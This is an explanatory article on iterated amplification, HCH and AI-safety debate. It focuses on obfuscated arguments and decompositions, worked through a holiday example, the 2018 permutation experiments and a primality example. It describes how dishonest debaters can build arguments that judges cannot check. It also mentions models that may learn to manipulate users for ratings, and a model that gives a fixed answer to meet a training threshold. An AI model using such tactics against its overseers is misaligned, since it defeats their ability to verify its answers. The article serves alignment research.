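# Obfuscated decompositions in iterated amplification and factored cognition

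## What factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification are

Factored cognition is the idea that many agents can solve a complex task together through small contributions, even if each knows little about the whole. Iterated amplification is a way of training a machine learning model that builds on this idea. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns from the result. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification tries to approach. It is an imaginary tree of people in which each person can ask copies of themselves questions, those copies can ask further copies, and so on. Paul Christiano devised HCH and iterated amplification for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

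Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification all depend on a decomposition, a way of splitting a question into subquestions whose answers someone then combines. Each agent's piece of work is a node in a tree. The node that holds the original question is the root, and a node that asks no subquestions is a leaf. If a decomposition has a fault that no single agent can notice, the tree can return a wrong answer even though every step looks right.

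### Why split a question among agents who know little

A model in training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. A program can provide that signal for a board game by counting the score, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network, or designing a city's transit system. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge somebody else's attempt. Waiting for the outcome eventually gives a signal, but for a transit system each data point takes ten years. If developers instead train on something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, the model may learn to manipulate users into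 giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same difficulty as a series of levels. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. At a harder level, the answer to a question may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to detect. Splitting the question into parts is one way to reach that level, since nobody then has to check the whole answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. The person in charge never reads the whole document. They look at small parts of it as needed and hand out questions that depend on smaller and smaller parts, until each remaining question depends on an isolated fact.

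Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition with human participants, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment on its project page *Factored Cognition*. The experiment starts with the questions you can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. It then lets you delegate up to 100 tasks during that time to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each of these assistants also gets 100 assistants, the tree contains 10,101 people who do about 2,500 hours of work in total, with nobody working for more than fifteen minutes.

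The narrow view at each node is deliberate. Ought wants to train models on how people deliberate, and the only concrete way it knows to get such data is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model can imitate those small actions, and a developer can then apply the imitation repeatedly. In a later primer, Ought contrasts supervising each step of the reasoning with supervising only the final result, and treats factored cognition as a prerequisite for supervising each step.

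### One tree on one question

Beth Barnes, who ran experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, explained HCH to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 using the example of deciding where to go on holiday. You pass subquestions to copies of yourself, and one copy looks up flight prices, another climates, and another travel restrictions. In a version with invented details, the traveller is an American with an expired passport who wants to leave in four weeks and is choosing between Bali and Alaska.

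| Node | Question | What the person there sees | What that person does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Bali or Alaska? | The question and three short answers | Fares, weather records, passport rules |
| Climate | Which of the two is warmer next month? | Weather records | The budget, the passport |
| Flights | What does a return flight to each cost? | Fares | The weather, the passport |
| Documents | Could I have a new passport in time for Bali? | The departure date and the leaf's answer | The passport office's web page |
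| Leaf under Documents | How long does a passport renewal take? | The passport office's page: six weeks as standard, two weeks by express service | The departure date, and that a holiday depends on the answer |

The leaf reports six weeks. The person at the documents node concludes that Bali is out, and the person at the root picks Alaska.

Barnes gives the reason people have for trusting such a tree: it consists entirely of humans who are trying to give a good answer, so its answers should be aligned with what a human wants. That is an argument about motives. It leaves open whether the pieces fit together, and the person best placed to see a misfit may be someone who was handed only one of the pieces. (The restriction is also awkward to reproduce with real people. Barnes points out that a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different participants, since anyone who worked at two nodes would carry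 context from one to the other.)

### One round of amplification

Nobody can run HCH, which calls for unlimited copies of a person. Iterated amplification builds up to it in rounds. Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the model in training, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working together with several copies of the model. Apart from some engineering, a round goes like this:

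1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ from the set of questions on which the developers train the model.
2. $H$ asks a subquestion and a copy of $X$ answers it. $H$ can use that answer in choosing the next subquestion, and continues up to a fixed number of them.
3. $H$ reads the subanswers and combines them into an answer $A$.
4. The developers train $X$ on the pair $(Q, A)$, so that it learns to give $A$ directly on receiving $Q$. This step is distillation.

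The next round starts with the improved model:

$$X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n))$$

To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training pairs. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network guides a computationally intensive search through possible moves. The search picks better moves than the network alone would, and the network then learns to predict the search's outcome. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. Its only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

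At the start $X$ answers at random, so $H$ ignores it and $X$ learns what $H$ can do alone. In OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, one such small task is to say whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. People then split slightly larger tasks into pieces the model can already handle, and the model trains on the combined results. Barnes describes the second model in the series as an imitation of a tree of depth two, in which a person has helpers who are each as good as a person working alone. Each further round adds a level to the tree.

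So at any moment only the top of the tree is actually carried out. In the holiday example, after a few rounds, the person at the root asks whether the new passport would come in time, a copy of the model answers "no", and nobody asks how long a renewal takes. A single call to the model has replaced the documents node and everything below it. The purpose of the method is to save calls, and in Ought's two-layer tree it reduces them from 10,100 to 100. Christiano and colleagues say that if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. They add that training discards the decomposition, and that the procedure the model has learned will generally not match it.

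Anyone who doubts an answer can still try full expansion, which means working out every node down to the leaves instead of trusting the model's answers at intermediate nodes. This is usually infeasible for the questions that motivate amplification. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

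### Debate and the obfuscated argument

The problem of decomposition trees that look sound but aren't was discovered in a rival scheme called debate. Two AI agents give answers to the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments. The hope is that a strong opponent would have attacked any weak branch, so the one path is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues make explicitly and call an empirical matter.

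*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported on debates in which people who knew physics argued over physics problems before judges who knew little. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where its few flawed steps are, and the argument is too large for a search to be likely to hit one. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long and correct argument. Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a thousand is flawed and the judge checks twenty at random, the judge finds it one time in fifty. Theorists had seen the possibility earlier, but Barnes and Christiano showed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, and they saw no reliable way to tell them from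 honest ones.

In debate, somebody wants the wrong answer to win, but in amplification nobody does. Christiano and colleagues point out that an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, with no top-level answer to defend. This is a reason for optimism, because nobody is searching for splits that hide their faults. However, people also have less incentive to look for the faults. Bob had every incentive to find out about the express passport service, whereas nobody in the cooperative tree had reason to look for that fact, even though it was on the leaf's screen. Barnes and Christiano thought that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. Barnes has since argued that an amplification tree can contain subquestions the model cannot answer and still look sound unless somebody expands it fully. A split that hides its faults in this way is an obfuscated decomposition.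 How often such splits arise when everybody is cooperating is partly an empirical question.

### Three ways for a cooperative tree to go wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong answer to a good subquestion. Suppose the person at the flights node mistakes a one-way fare to Bali for the return fare. The root combines the answers sensibly, but the traveller still overspends. Asking several copies the same question and taking the majority answer may catch the error. However, copies of one person or model will quite possibly misread the page in the same way, and voting cannot remove such correlated errors.

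A decomposition can also include subquestions that no copy can answer, as when the person at the root asks whether it will rain in Bali on the exact days of a trip four weeks away. A copy will still send back a best guess, and the person at the root can't tell a guessed "probably not" from one that somebody has checked. The fault lies in the decomposition, because a more careful copy at the receiving node could at best admit ignorance. An obfuscated decomposition is the most troublesome form of this fault, because its unanswerable questions look ordinary.

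The third fault, which sent the traveller to Alaska, is that information never travels up the tree. Each answer was fair given what the person had in front of them. A standard renewal does take six weeks, which is more than four. The express service would have changed the decision, but the person at the leaf who could see it did not know that the date mattered, and the person who knew the date could not see the page. A shift in the meaning of a word can cause the same problem. In one of the physics debates, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with an air bubble inside it. Barnes told Filan that a judge who sees only one of the contexts reads the word naturally and has no way to notice the conflict. A dishonest debater could exploit this, and two copies in a cooperative tree might easily do it by accident.

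The border between these faults is not sharp, since one could equally blame the person at the documents node for not asking for the fastest way to get a passport. The faults differ more clearly in how much a reviewer would need to see to find them. Anyone who rechecks that one node can spot a misread fare. To find the lost express service, a reviewer has to compare the leaf's page with the departure date, and after distillation there is no leaf to look at.

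## The 2018 amplification experiments, where the decomposition was known to be sound

The first test of iterated amplification as a training method avoided the problem of bad decompositions. Christiano and colleagues picked five puzzles that ordinary algorithms can solve, wrote correct rules for splitting each one into parts, and trained a model from those rules without showing it the solutions. Christiano and Amodei announced the work in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) and called the puzzles toy tasks with direct solutions that "we pretend we don't know". They had not yet put a person in the loop because that would have added complications. The experiments therefore tested only whether a model can learn to answer hard questions from its own answers to easier ones when the splits are correct.

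### Five puzzles and a program that splits them

In each puzzle, the model $X$ receives a set of facts, which Christiano and colleagues call the context, and answers questions about it. A hand-coded program replaces the person $H$.

| Puzzle | Facts in the context | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule $\sigma$ that sends each of 64 elements to a different one | Where does $x$ end up after $k$ applications of $\sigma$? | Ask for half as many applications, then for the same number again from there; add one step if $k$ is odd | 7,000 |
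| Sequential assignments | A table for a function $f$ and 64 definitions, such as $x := f(y,z)$ | What is the value of $x$? | Look up the definition, ask for $y$ and $z$, look up $f(y,z)$ | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What do the values add up to over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
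| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Ask for the next point on the route, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Separate trees on 64 points, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to the tree that contains $x$? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |

The program never sees the whole context. It gets facts through lookups such as "What is $\sigma(5)$?", which always return the correct answer because $X$ plays no part in them. $X$, however, reads the entire context once and reuses that reading for every question about it, which speeds up training about tenfold. So the experiments reproduce only half of the narrow view that factored cognition prescribes. The copies of $X$ don't know why their questions are being asked, but they have access to all the facts,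 like helpers in the holiday example who could read every web page.

Four processes run in parallel. The first draws a question, lets the program and $X$ answer it together, and stores every decision the program makes. The second trains $H'$, the model that imitates the overseer, on those decisions. The third answers more questions with $H'$ in place of the program, and the fourth trains $X$ on the results. $H'$ has to keep learning because it must predict how the program will react to subanswers, which change as $X$ changes. To make the subanswers change more slowly, the researchers took them from an average of $X$ over roughly its last 1,000 training batches instead of from the latest version.

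### Close to supervised learning, with far fewer examples

Christiano and colleagues compared each amplified model with one trained on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. The amplified models nearly matched the supervised models on all five puzzles and needed at worst modestly more training steps. They also needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training pair took between three and ten calls to $X$ and $H'$, and the researchers trained on each pair about ten times before discarding it, so producing a pair took roughly as much computation as learning from it.

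Amplification needed far fewer examples than supervised learning. It called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, whereas supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers. This matters because in a real application a person would do the program's job. Christiano and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold for realistic tasks because, they argue, splitting a question is strictly easier than solving it without help from $X$. They also expect the numbers to be much larger for such tasks, since $H'$ might have to be a good language model just to imitate a person's splits. The experiments aimed only to match supervised learning's performance, because nobody expected a model trained without correct answers to beat one trained with them.

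### How a wrong answer disappears, and how it stays

Take a permutation of eight elements that moves them round in a circle:

$$1 \to 3 \to 6 \to 2 \to 8 \to 5 \to 7 \to 4 \to 1$$

Write $\sigma^k(x)$ for the element that lies $k$ steps on from $x$. Then $\sigma^2(1)=6$ and $\sigma^4(1)=8$.

Suppose the question $\sigma^4(1)$ comes up at the start of training, when $X$ answers at random. The program asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$, and $X$ answers 5. The program then asks for $\sigma^2(5)$, and $X$ answers 2, so the wrong answer 2 goes into the training data. The program doesn't need $X$ for squares, however. To find $\sigma^2(1)$, it looks up $\sigma(1)=3$ and $\sigma(3)=6$ and reports 6. The targets for squares are therefore right from the start, and $X$ learns to square. The next time $\sigma^4(1)$ comes up, $X$ answers $\sigma^2(1)=6$ and $\sigma^2(6)=8$, and the correct answer, 8, goes into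 the training data.

The old wrong pairs do no lasting harm, because the researchers discard each pair after about ten uses and compute new ones with the current $X$. (They draw the permutations at random, so exactly the same question will rarely return. What the new pairs overwrite is the way $X$ handles fourth powers in general.)

Now suppose that $X$ has mostly learned to square but always answers $\sigma^2(6)=5$. The program still computes the correct answer, 8, whenever that square comes up as a training question, but $X$ fails to learn it. To compute $\sigma^4(1)$, the program gets $\sigma^2(1)=6$ and then $\sigma^2(6)=5$ from $X$, so it returns 5. That wrong answer becomes the training target for $\sigma^4(1)$, and the better $X$ learns, the more reliably it repeats the mistake. For $\sigma^8(1)$, $X$ supplies $\sigma^4(1)=5$ and then, correctly, $\sigma^4(5)=3$. The program returns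 3, but the correct answer is 1, because eight steps around a circle of eight lead back to the start.

Every split and every combination in this example is correct. The program cannot detect the error, since 5 is as plausible an element as 8. The training process would not detect it either, because it moves on to larger puzzles once $X$ reproduces at least 85% of the stored answers, and $X$ can reproduce a wrong stored answer as well as a right one. Finding the error requires an answer key or a full expansion. A full expansion takes only four lookups for a fourth power but becomes impractical for harder questions.

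The programs for some of the other puzzles check the subanswers and can return a question mark when these contradict each other or don't determine an answer. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program queries $X$ for the next point on the route, then looks up whether a link to that point exists. It also gets an alternative, sometimes by querying $X$ again and sometimes by picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever point is closer to the destination according to $X$. A random neighbour can therefore replace a poor answer that $X$ keeps giving. The link check catches only impossible routes. A neighbour on an unnecessarily long route passes it, and the comparison with the alternative depends on distances that come from $X$.

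### Accuracy by depth

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for questions that need different numbers of levels of splitting. Squares and cubes need one level, powers from 4 to 7 need two, and powers from 32 to 63 need five. The amplified system soon gets the squares and cubes almost perfectly right, as it needs no help from $X$ there. Write $a_X(d)$ for the accuracy of $X$ alone at depth $d$, and $a_{\mathrm{Amp}}(d)$ for the accuracy of $H'$ and $X$ working together. The curves follow the pattern

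$$a_X(d+1) < a_{\mathrm{Amp}}(d+1) < a_X(d)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $X$ learns by imitating the amplified system and doesn't copy it perfectly. The right-hand one holds because the amplified system needs several correct answers from depth $d$ to get one question right at depth $d+1$. Christiano and colleagues describe this second loss as slight. (Accuracy also falls each time the puzzles grow, which gives the curves a sawtooth shape, but that is an artefact of the training schedule.)

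A rough bound shows how small the errors have to be. Suppose that $X$ departs from its training targets on a fraction $\delta$ of the questions at every depth, and that $H'$ makes no mistakes. A question at depth $d+1$ needs two answers from depth $d$, so the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e(d+1) \le 2\,e(d) + \delta, \qquad e(1)=\delta, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad e(d) \le (2^d-1)\,\delta$$

At depth five the error can reach 31 times $\delta$. If $X$ misses its target on one question in a thousand, up to about 3% of the answers to the highest powers may be wrong. This is the worst case, and the error rate would be lower if some errors fell on the same questions. The bound roughly doubles with each further level, and real questions may need many more than five levels.

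Imitation can also reduce errors. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, listed robustness to noise among the open questions about the method. Richard Möhn then added deliberate overseer failures to the 2018 code and trained a tiny model on easy versions of the puzzles. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), he reports that $X$ became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it. This is probably because scattered mistakes follow no pattern that the model could learn. It does learn systematic mistakes, such as the blind spot above. Möhn warns that the experiments gave few insights and that his own mistakes made some of the results useless.

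Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, measured a related effect without splitting problems into subproblems. They trained a small model on correct additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round the model labelled 50,000 additions one digit longer and then trained on its own labels. It reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy. The same procedure failed on multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, because errors in one round's labels spoiled the next round. Filtering the labels by length and by majority vote was enough to make it work. Lee and colleagues kept the labels from earlier rounds in the training data, whereas Christiano and colleagues, in their amplification experiments, threw old pairs away and computed new ones, and this difference may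 matter.

### What had to be true for this to work

In the 2018 puzzles, $X$ could learn to answer every subquestion. Every split ultimately relied on lookups with correct answers, and the supervised runs confirmed that a network of this kind could learn the intermediate answers. Other tasks are easy to split but have subquestions that a model can't learn to answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplication. It is easy to split $8 \times 17$ into $8 \times 10$ and $8 \times 7$, but a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one step, even from correct answers. More generally, no model can be expected to compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. Where compression fails, $X$ keeps giving wrong subanswers, and the errors pass to the levels above.

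The training questions also had to cover every subquestion that the program would ask. For permutation powering, the researchers first chose how many binary digits $k$ should have and then filled in the digits at random, so each of the five possible lengths received a fifth of the questions. Halving $k$ removes one binary digit, so every subquestion is about a power one digit shorter. If they had drawn $k$ evenly from 2 to 63, only 2 questions in 62 would have been squares or cubes, which all the higher powers depend on. If they had left out the powers from 16 to 31, $X$ would not have been trained on the subquestions for powers 32 to 63, and nothing would have corrected its answers to them.

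Christiano and colleagues list this as a simplification, because they could start from a suitable set of questions. In a realistic setting, a developer would start with the questions people care about and would have to add the rest. That looks hard to do in advance, because someone writing training questions for a transit-planning model doesn't know what a person will ask three levels down.

The splits were correct by construction, because $\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$ is a mathematical identity and $\sigma^k(6)$ means the same thing at every node. A wrong answer could come only from $X$ or from $H'$ mispredicting the program, so an obfuscated decomposition could not arise. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits people would produce. The puzzles also came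 with answer keys, which made it easy to measure how well the method worked, whereas the tasks that motivate amplification have none. $X$ learned by copying answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead reward $X$ for answers that the amplified system rates highly, a form of training they did not try.

### Amplification since 2018

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full amplification loop, with a person choosing the subquestions, on tasks without a known decomposition. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues counted the 2018 paper as the only implementation of iterated amplification and knew of no published work on natural-language tasks. They proposed high-school mathematics as a next step but were not working on it.

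Later researchers have taken up parts of the idea. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) surveys such work, including a system that summarises sections of a book and then summarises the summaries, using human feedback. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model plans its own subquestions and sends them to copies that never see the whole problem. This is a technique for running a model, not a round of amplification.

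The name has since acquired another meaning. Deep Cogito says in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) that it trains language models with up to 671 billion parameters by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computation to find a better solution, then learns to produce the improved reasoning directly. This method still alternates between a slow process and a fast imitation of it, but the training targets come from the model's own search rather than an overseer's decompositions.

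## A prime-factor question that a tree of agents answers wrongly

The 2018 puzzles contained no subquestions that the model couldn't learn to answer. Barnes discussed trees that do contain such subquestions in a reply under her and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments, where a reader had asked why the problem should matter for amplification. She said that such a tree may return a wrong answer, and that people can't always tell it from a good tree with the right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

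Her reply contained no example. The post has a simple one for debate, about prime numbers, which can be adapted to a cooperative tree with only a few changes.

### From a debate to a cooperative tree

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is composite, meaning it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but finding those divisors is very hard. In Barnes and Christiano's example, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (a prime number counts as having none). The honest debater reports the result of a primality test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that no prime factor is smaller than some number $X$ and that none is larger, choosing $X$ so that both claims seem about equally likely.

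The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which one was false could factor RSA-2048, since about a thousand such choices, each halving the range, would find a factor. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof.

Barnes told Filan that she regards the trees in debate and amplification as closely analogous. If a dishonest debater has a winning strategy, she expects it to correspond to a problem that amplification might have. If no dishonest strategy can win or even force a draw, amplification should work. To convert the example to amplification, one can turn each claim into a question and give it to a copy of the model. There is then no dishonest debater to choose the split on purpose, but a cooperative person could easily choose the same split, because it follows from the definition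 of a prime number.

### Ten copies look for a divisor of 10,403

This example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The person at the root of the tree, $H$, wants to know whether $N = 10403$ is prime. A composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102, so $H$ only has to consider the candidates from 2 to 101. $H$ divides them into ten intervals of ten (2 to 11, 12 to 21, ..., 92 to 101) and asks ten copies of the model $X$, one per interval, whether $N$ has a divisor in that interval. This decomposition is valid, since $N$ is prime exactly when the true answer to all ten questions is "no".

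Now pretend that division by candidate divisors is hard, so that no copy can try out the ten numbers in its interval. A copy can still work out remainders on division by $N$ itself, which is enough for a primality test that goes back to Fermat. If $N$ were prime, $2^{N-1}$ would leave the remainder 1 on division by $N$. Thirteen squarings and four doublings give

$$2^{10402} \equiv 9296 \pmod{10403}$$

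The remainder isn't 1, so $N$ is composite. Each copy can therefore infer that $N$ has a divisor between 2 and 101, but not where it is. If all ten intervals are equally likely to contain it (a simplification, because the low ones contain more primes), each copy should be 90% confident that its own interval has no divisor. All ten copies reply "no, 90% sure", and nine of them are correct. The copy with the interval from 92 to 101 is wrong, because $10403 = 101 \times 103$.

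If $H$ accepts the ten answers as correct, the tree returns "prime". A more careful $H$ might multiply the probabilities as if the answers were independent, which gives $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ for "prime". This favors "composite", but still leaves about a one-in-three chance of "prime", which every copy could have ruled out. A single copy of $X$ that runs the test on the original question answers "composite". Asking several copies about each interval and taking a vote would not help, since they would all make the same best guess.

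A finer split makes matters slightly worse. With $m$ equally likely intervals, the independent calculation gives

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^m \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

If a hundred copies each take one candidate, every copy is 99% sure of its "no", so each answer looks more reliable than before. The estimate for "prime" rises from 0.35 to 0.37.

### The fact that no answer contains

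What the copies know together is that exactly one interval contains a divisor. (There can't be two, because 103 lies outside the range.) This is a fact about all the intervals jointly, and none of the ten answers expresses it. Write $p_i$ for the probability that interval $i$ contains a divisor. Taken separately, the ten probabilities determine the chance that there is no divisor anywhere only within wide limits:

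$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{no divisor}) \;\le\; 1-\max_i p_i$$

With every $p_i = 0.1$, the chance that $N$ is prime could be anything from 0 to 0.9. It is 0 if the ten possibilities exclude one another, as they do in this case, and 0.9 if they are either all true or all false. $H$ cannot work out which case applies from the ten answers alone. In the holiday example, one leaf had the missing fact about the passport office. In this tree, every copy knows the missing fact but has no reason to mention it when asked about one interval.

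$H$ could accept "prime" only if the lower limit is high. That rule would prevent the mistake however finely $H$ splits the range, but it would also reject sound trees. If a correct argument has a hundred steps and a copy is 99% sure of each, the lower limit is again 0, and $H$ sees a hundred answers at 99%, just as in the search with one candidate per copy. This is one way a good tree and a bad one can look alike from the root. Barnes and Christiano found the same symmetry in debate.

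Their debate rules contain a partial remedy. The debaters must give each answer on the assumption that the earlier answers are right. An honest debater who knows that claims A and B can't both be true can then call A 50% likely, and B 0% likely given A. In the cooperative tree, $H$ would ask about the intervals in order and mention the earlier answers each time. The second copy would hear that there is no divisor from 2 to 11, which leaves nine possible intervals, and would put the chance of "none here either" at 8/9. The last copy would hear that there is no divisor from 2 to 91 and conclude that there must be one between 92 and 101. The probabilities now multiply to the right result:

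$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0$$

This works because ten short answers fit into one question. In a tree with many levels, each question would have to include the answers from all the earlier branches, so the copies would no longer work with little context. Barnes and Christiano already used this rule in their debates, and they still consider obfuscated arguments an unsolved problem.

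### What the model learns from the wrong answer

Suppose $H$ took the answers at face value. The pair ("Is 10403 prime?", "prime") goes into the training data, and distillation teaches $X$ to repeat it. The tree gets many other numbers right, because a copy given the interval from 2 to 11 can see that an even number has a divisor there. It gets composite numbers wrong when they have no easily recognisable divisor, and because this pattern is regular, $X$ learns the mistakes too. $X$ could have answered "composite" before this round of amplification, but the training teaches it to answer "prime".

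This assumes the model already has a primality test. The 2018 models had none, but a developer today would probably start with a language model that had learned a great deal from its training text. Barnes mentioned to Filan that debate could start from such a model.

A model without a test can also reach the same wrong answer through training. Suppose that in an early round $H$ and the copies check every candidate in an interval, so all the stored answers are correct. $X$ must then learn to answer the interval question in one step. If $X$ can't learn a shortcut, and one training number in ten has a divisor in the interval, its best strategy is always to answer "no". It would then match 90% of the stored answers, which is above the 85% threshold of the 2018 experiments. The next round would rely on a model whose answers give no information about any particular number's divisors.

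### Full expansion and its price

When the tree is fully expanded, each of the ten copies passes each of its ten candidates to a separate copy, and the copy that receives 101 finds that it divides 10,403. An ideal HCH therefore correctly answers "composite". The decomposition is sound, and the error appears only when a model's guess replaces the lower part of the tree.

| How $H$ gets the answer | Calls to copies | Result |
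|---|---|---|
| Ten answers at face value | 10 | Prime |
| Ten answers multiplied as independent | 10 | 35% likely to be prime |
| Ten answers, each given the earlier ones | 10 | Composite |
| One copy runs the primality test | 1 | Composite |
| Full expansion | 110 | Composite, with 101 as a divisor |

For RSA-2048, the candidates run up to about $2^{1024}$, or roughly $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. A tree that splits the range into ten parts at each node would need only about 308 levels, but its bottom level would have far more leaves than the observable universe has atoms. Including only primes would cut the number of leaves by a factor of about 700, which makes no practical difference. Distillation can't avoid this problem either, because a model that answered the interval questions correctly would in effect have learned to factor RSA-2048.

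Barnes and Christiano draw a general conclusion about debate from cases like this. Proofs about earlier versions of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and under that assumption debate could settle questions whose full argument is exponentially long. If the honest debater has limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano think that one can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater can verify with its own resources. The argument may still be much too long for a person to read, but it may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They also point out that somebody with enough computing power to check every step can simply run a checker over the complete proof and doesn't need a clever debate procedure. The same goes for a developer with enough computing power to expand the whole tree.

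### Choosing a better decomposition

$H$ could avoid the trouble by splitting the question differently. One copy could work out the remainder of $2^{10402}$, and another could say whether a prime number could leave any remainder other than 1. The first question can be split further by halving the exponent, since $2^{10402} = (2^{5201})^2$, much as the 2018 program halved the powers of a permutation. A copy can then answer each subquestion, and a person can check any of them.

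Because this alternative exists, Barnes and Christiano don't believe that the RSA example, which they present as a simplistic illustration, would cause problems in a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the opponent can't find an error in the proof, that is evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 isn't evidence that it has none. They think people should be able to recognise such dishonest arguments and rule them out. Barnes conceded much the same on the podcast when Filan pointed out that primality is easy to test. The same doubt applies to the cooperative tree, since anybody who knows that factoring is hard would distrust ten confident reports that there is no factor. The example shows how a sound decomposition can produce a wrong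 answer, but it is poor evidence that a careful person would be fooled.

The difficulty returns when $H$ doesn't know which subquestions are hard. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice something suspicious, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Amplification is meant for questions beyond the competence of $H$, so $H$ would often be in the same position as Barnes with quantum physics. $H$ could ask $X$ to propose the split, but would then have to judge the proposal. Barnes and Christiano think the obfuscated arguments from their physics debates were harder to tell from honest ones than the RSA argument is, and they note that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

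A good split may also not exist. An expert's reason for believing something can be structured very differently from any argument a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write, in a reasonable time, a justification that a layperson could verify step by step.

### Comparing the tree with the model's own answer

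Another safeguard is to ask $X$ the original question directly and compare its answer with the tree's. In the example, the tree returns "prime" and $X$ returns "composite", so $H$ knows that one of the answers is wrong. In this case $H$ can also find out which one is right, because $X$ can show its calculation and a person can repeat the seventeen multiplications.

Often a model will have no such convenient evidence to show. Barnes described to Filan a model that has learned from many examples that one approach to a physics problem tends to work better than another. It has no logical argument for this, only a record of success in its training data, which it won't retain in detail. If the tree contradicts such a model, $H$ has to choose between a chain of reasonable steps and an unexplained answer. Trusting the model would defeat the purpose of amplification, but trusting the tree would teach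 the model something false if the tree contains an obfuscated decomposition.

A disagreement is still a useful warning, because $H$ can use it to decide which trees to expand further. The comparison has to happen before distillation, because afterwards $X$ has learned the tree's answer and the two agree. The comparison would also have revealed nothing about the model that had no test and said "no" for every interval.

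### Letting copies say "I don't know"

The copies in the example are guessing and could admit it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* allows "I don't know" as an answer in its formal model of debate and recasts the factoring example with many intervals. A dishonest debater claims to be able to determine that each interval is empty, when the true answer for each is "I don't know". At most two of these claims are false, since the number has only two prime factors, but the opponent has to check every interval to find one, which makes debate inefficient. In a cooperative tree, no agent has a motive to claim such an ability. If ten copies admit that they don't know, $H$ learns that the split is useless and can try another.

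The copies then need a rule for when to say "I don't know", and a confidence threshold won't work. If a copy must say it whenever it is less than 95% sure, the ten copies will, but a hundred copies with one candidate each will be 99% sure and will all say "no". The rule should depend on whether a copy has checked its candidates or is only relying on how rare divisors are.

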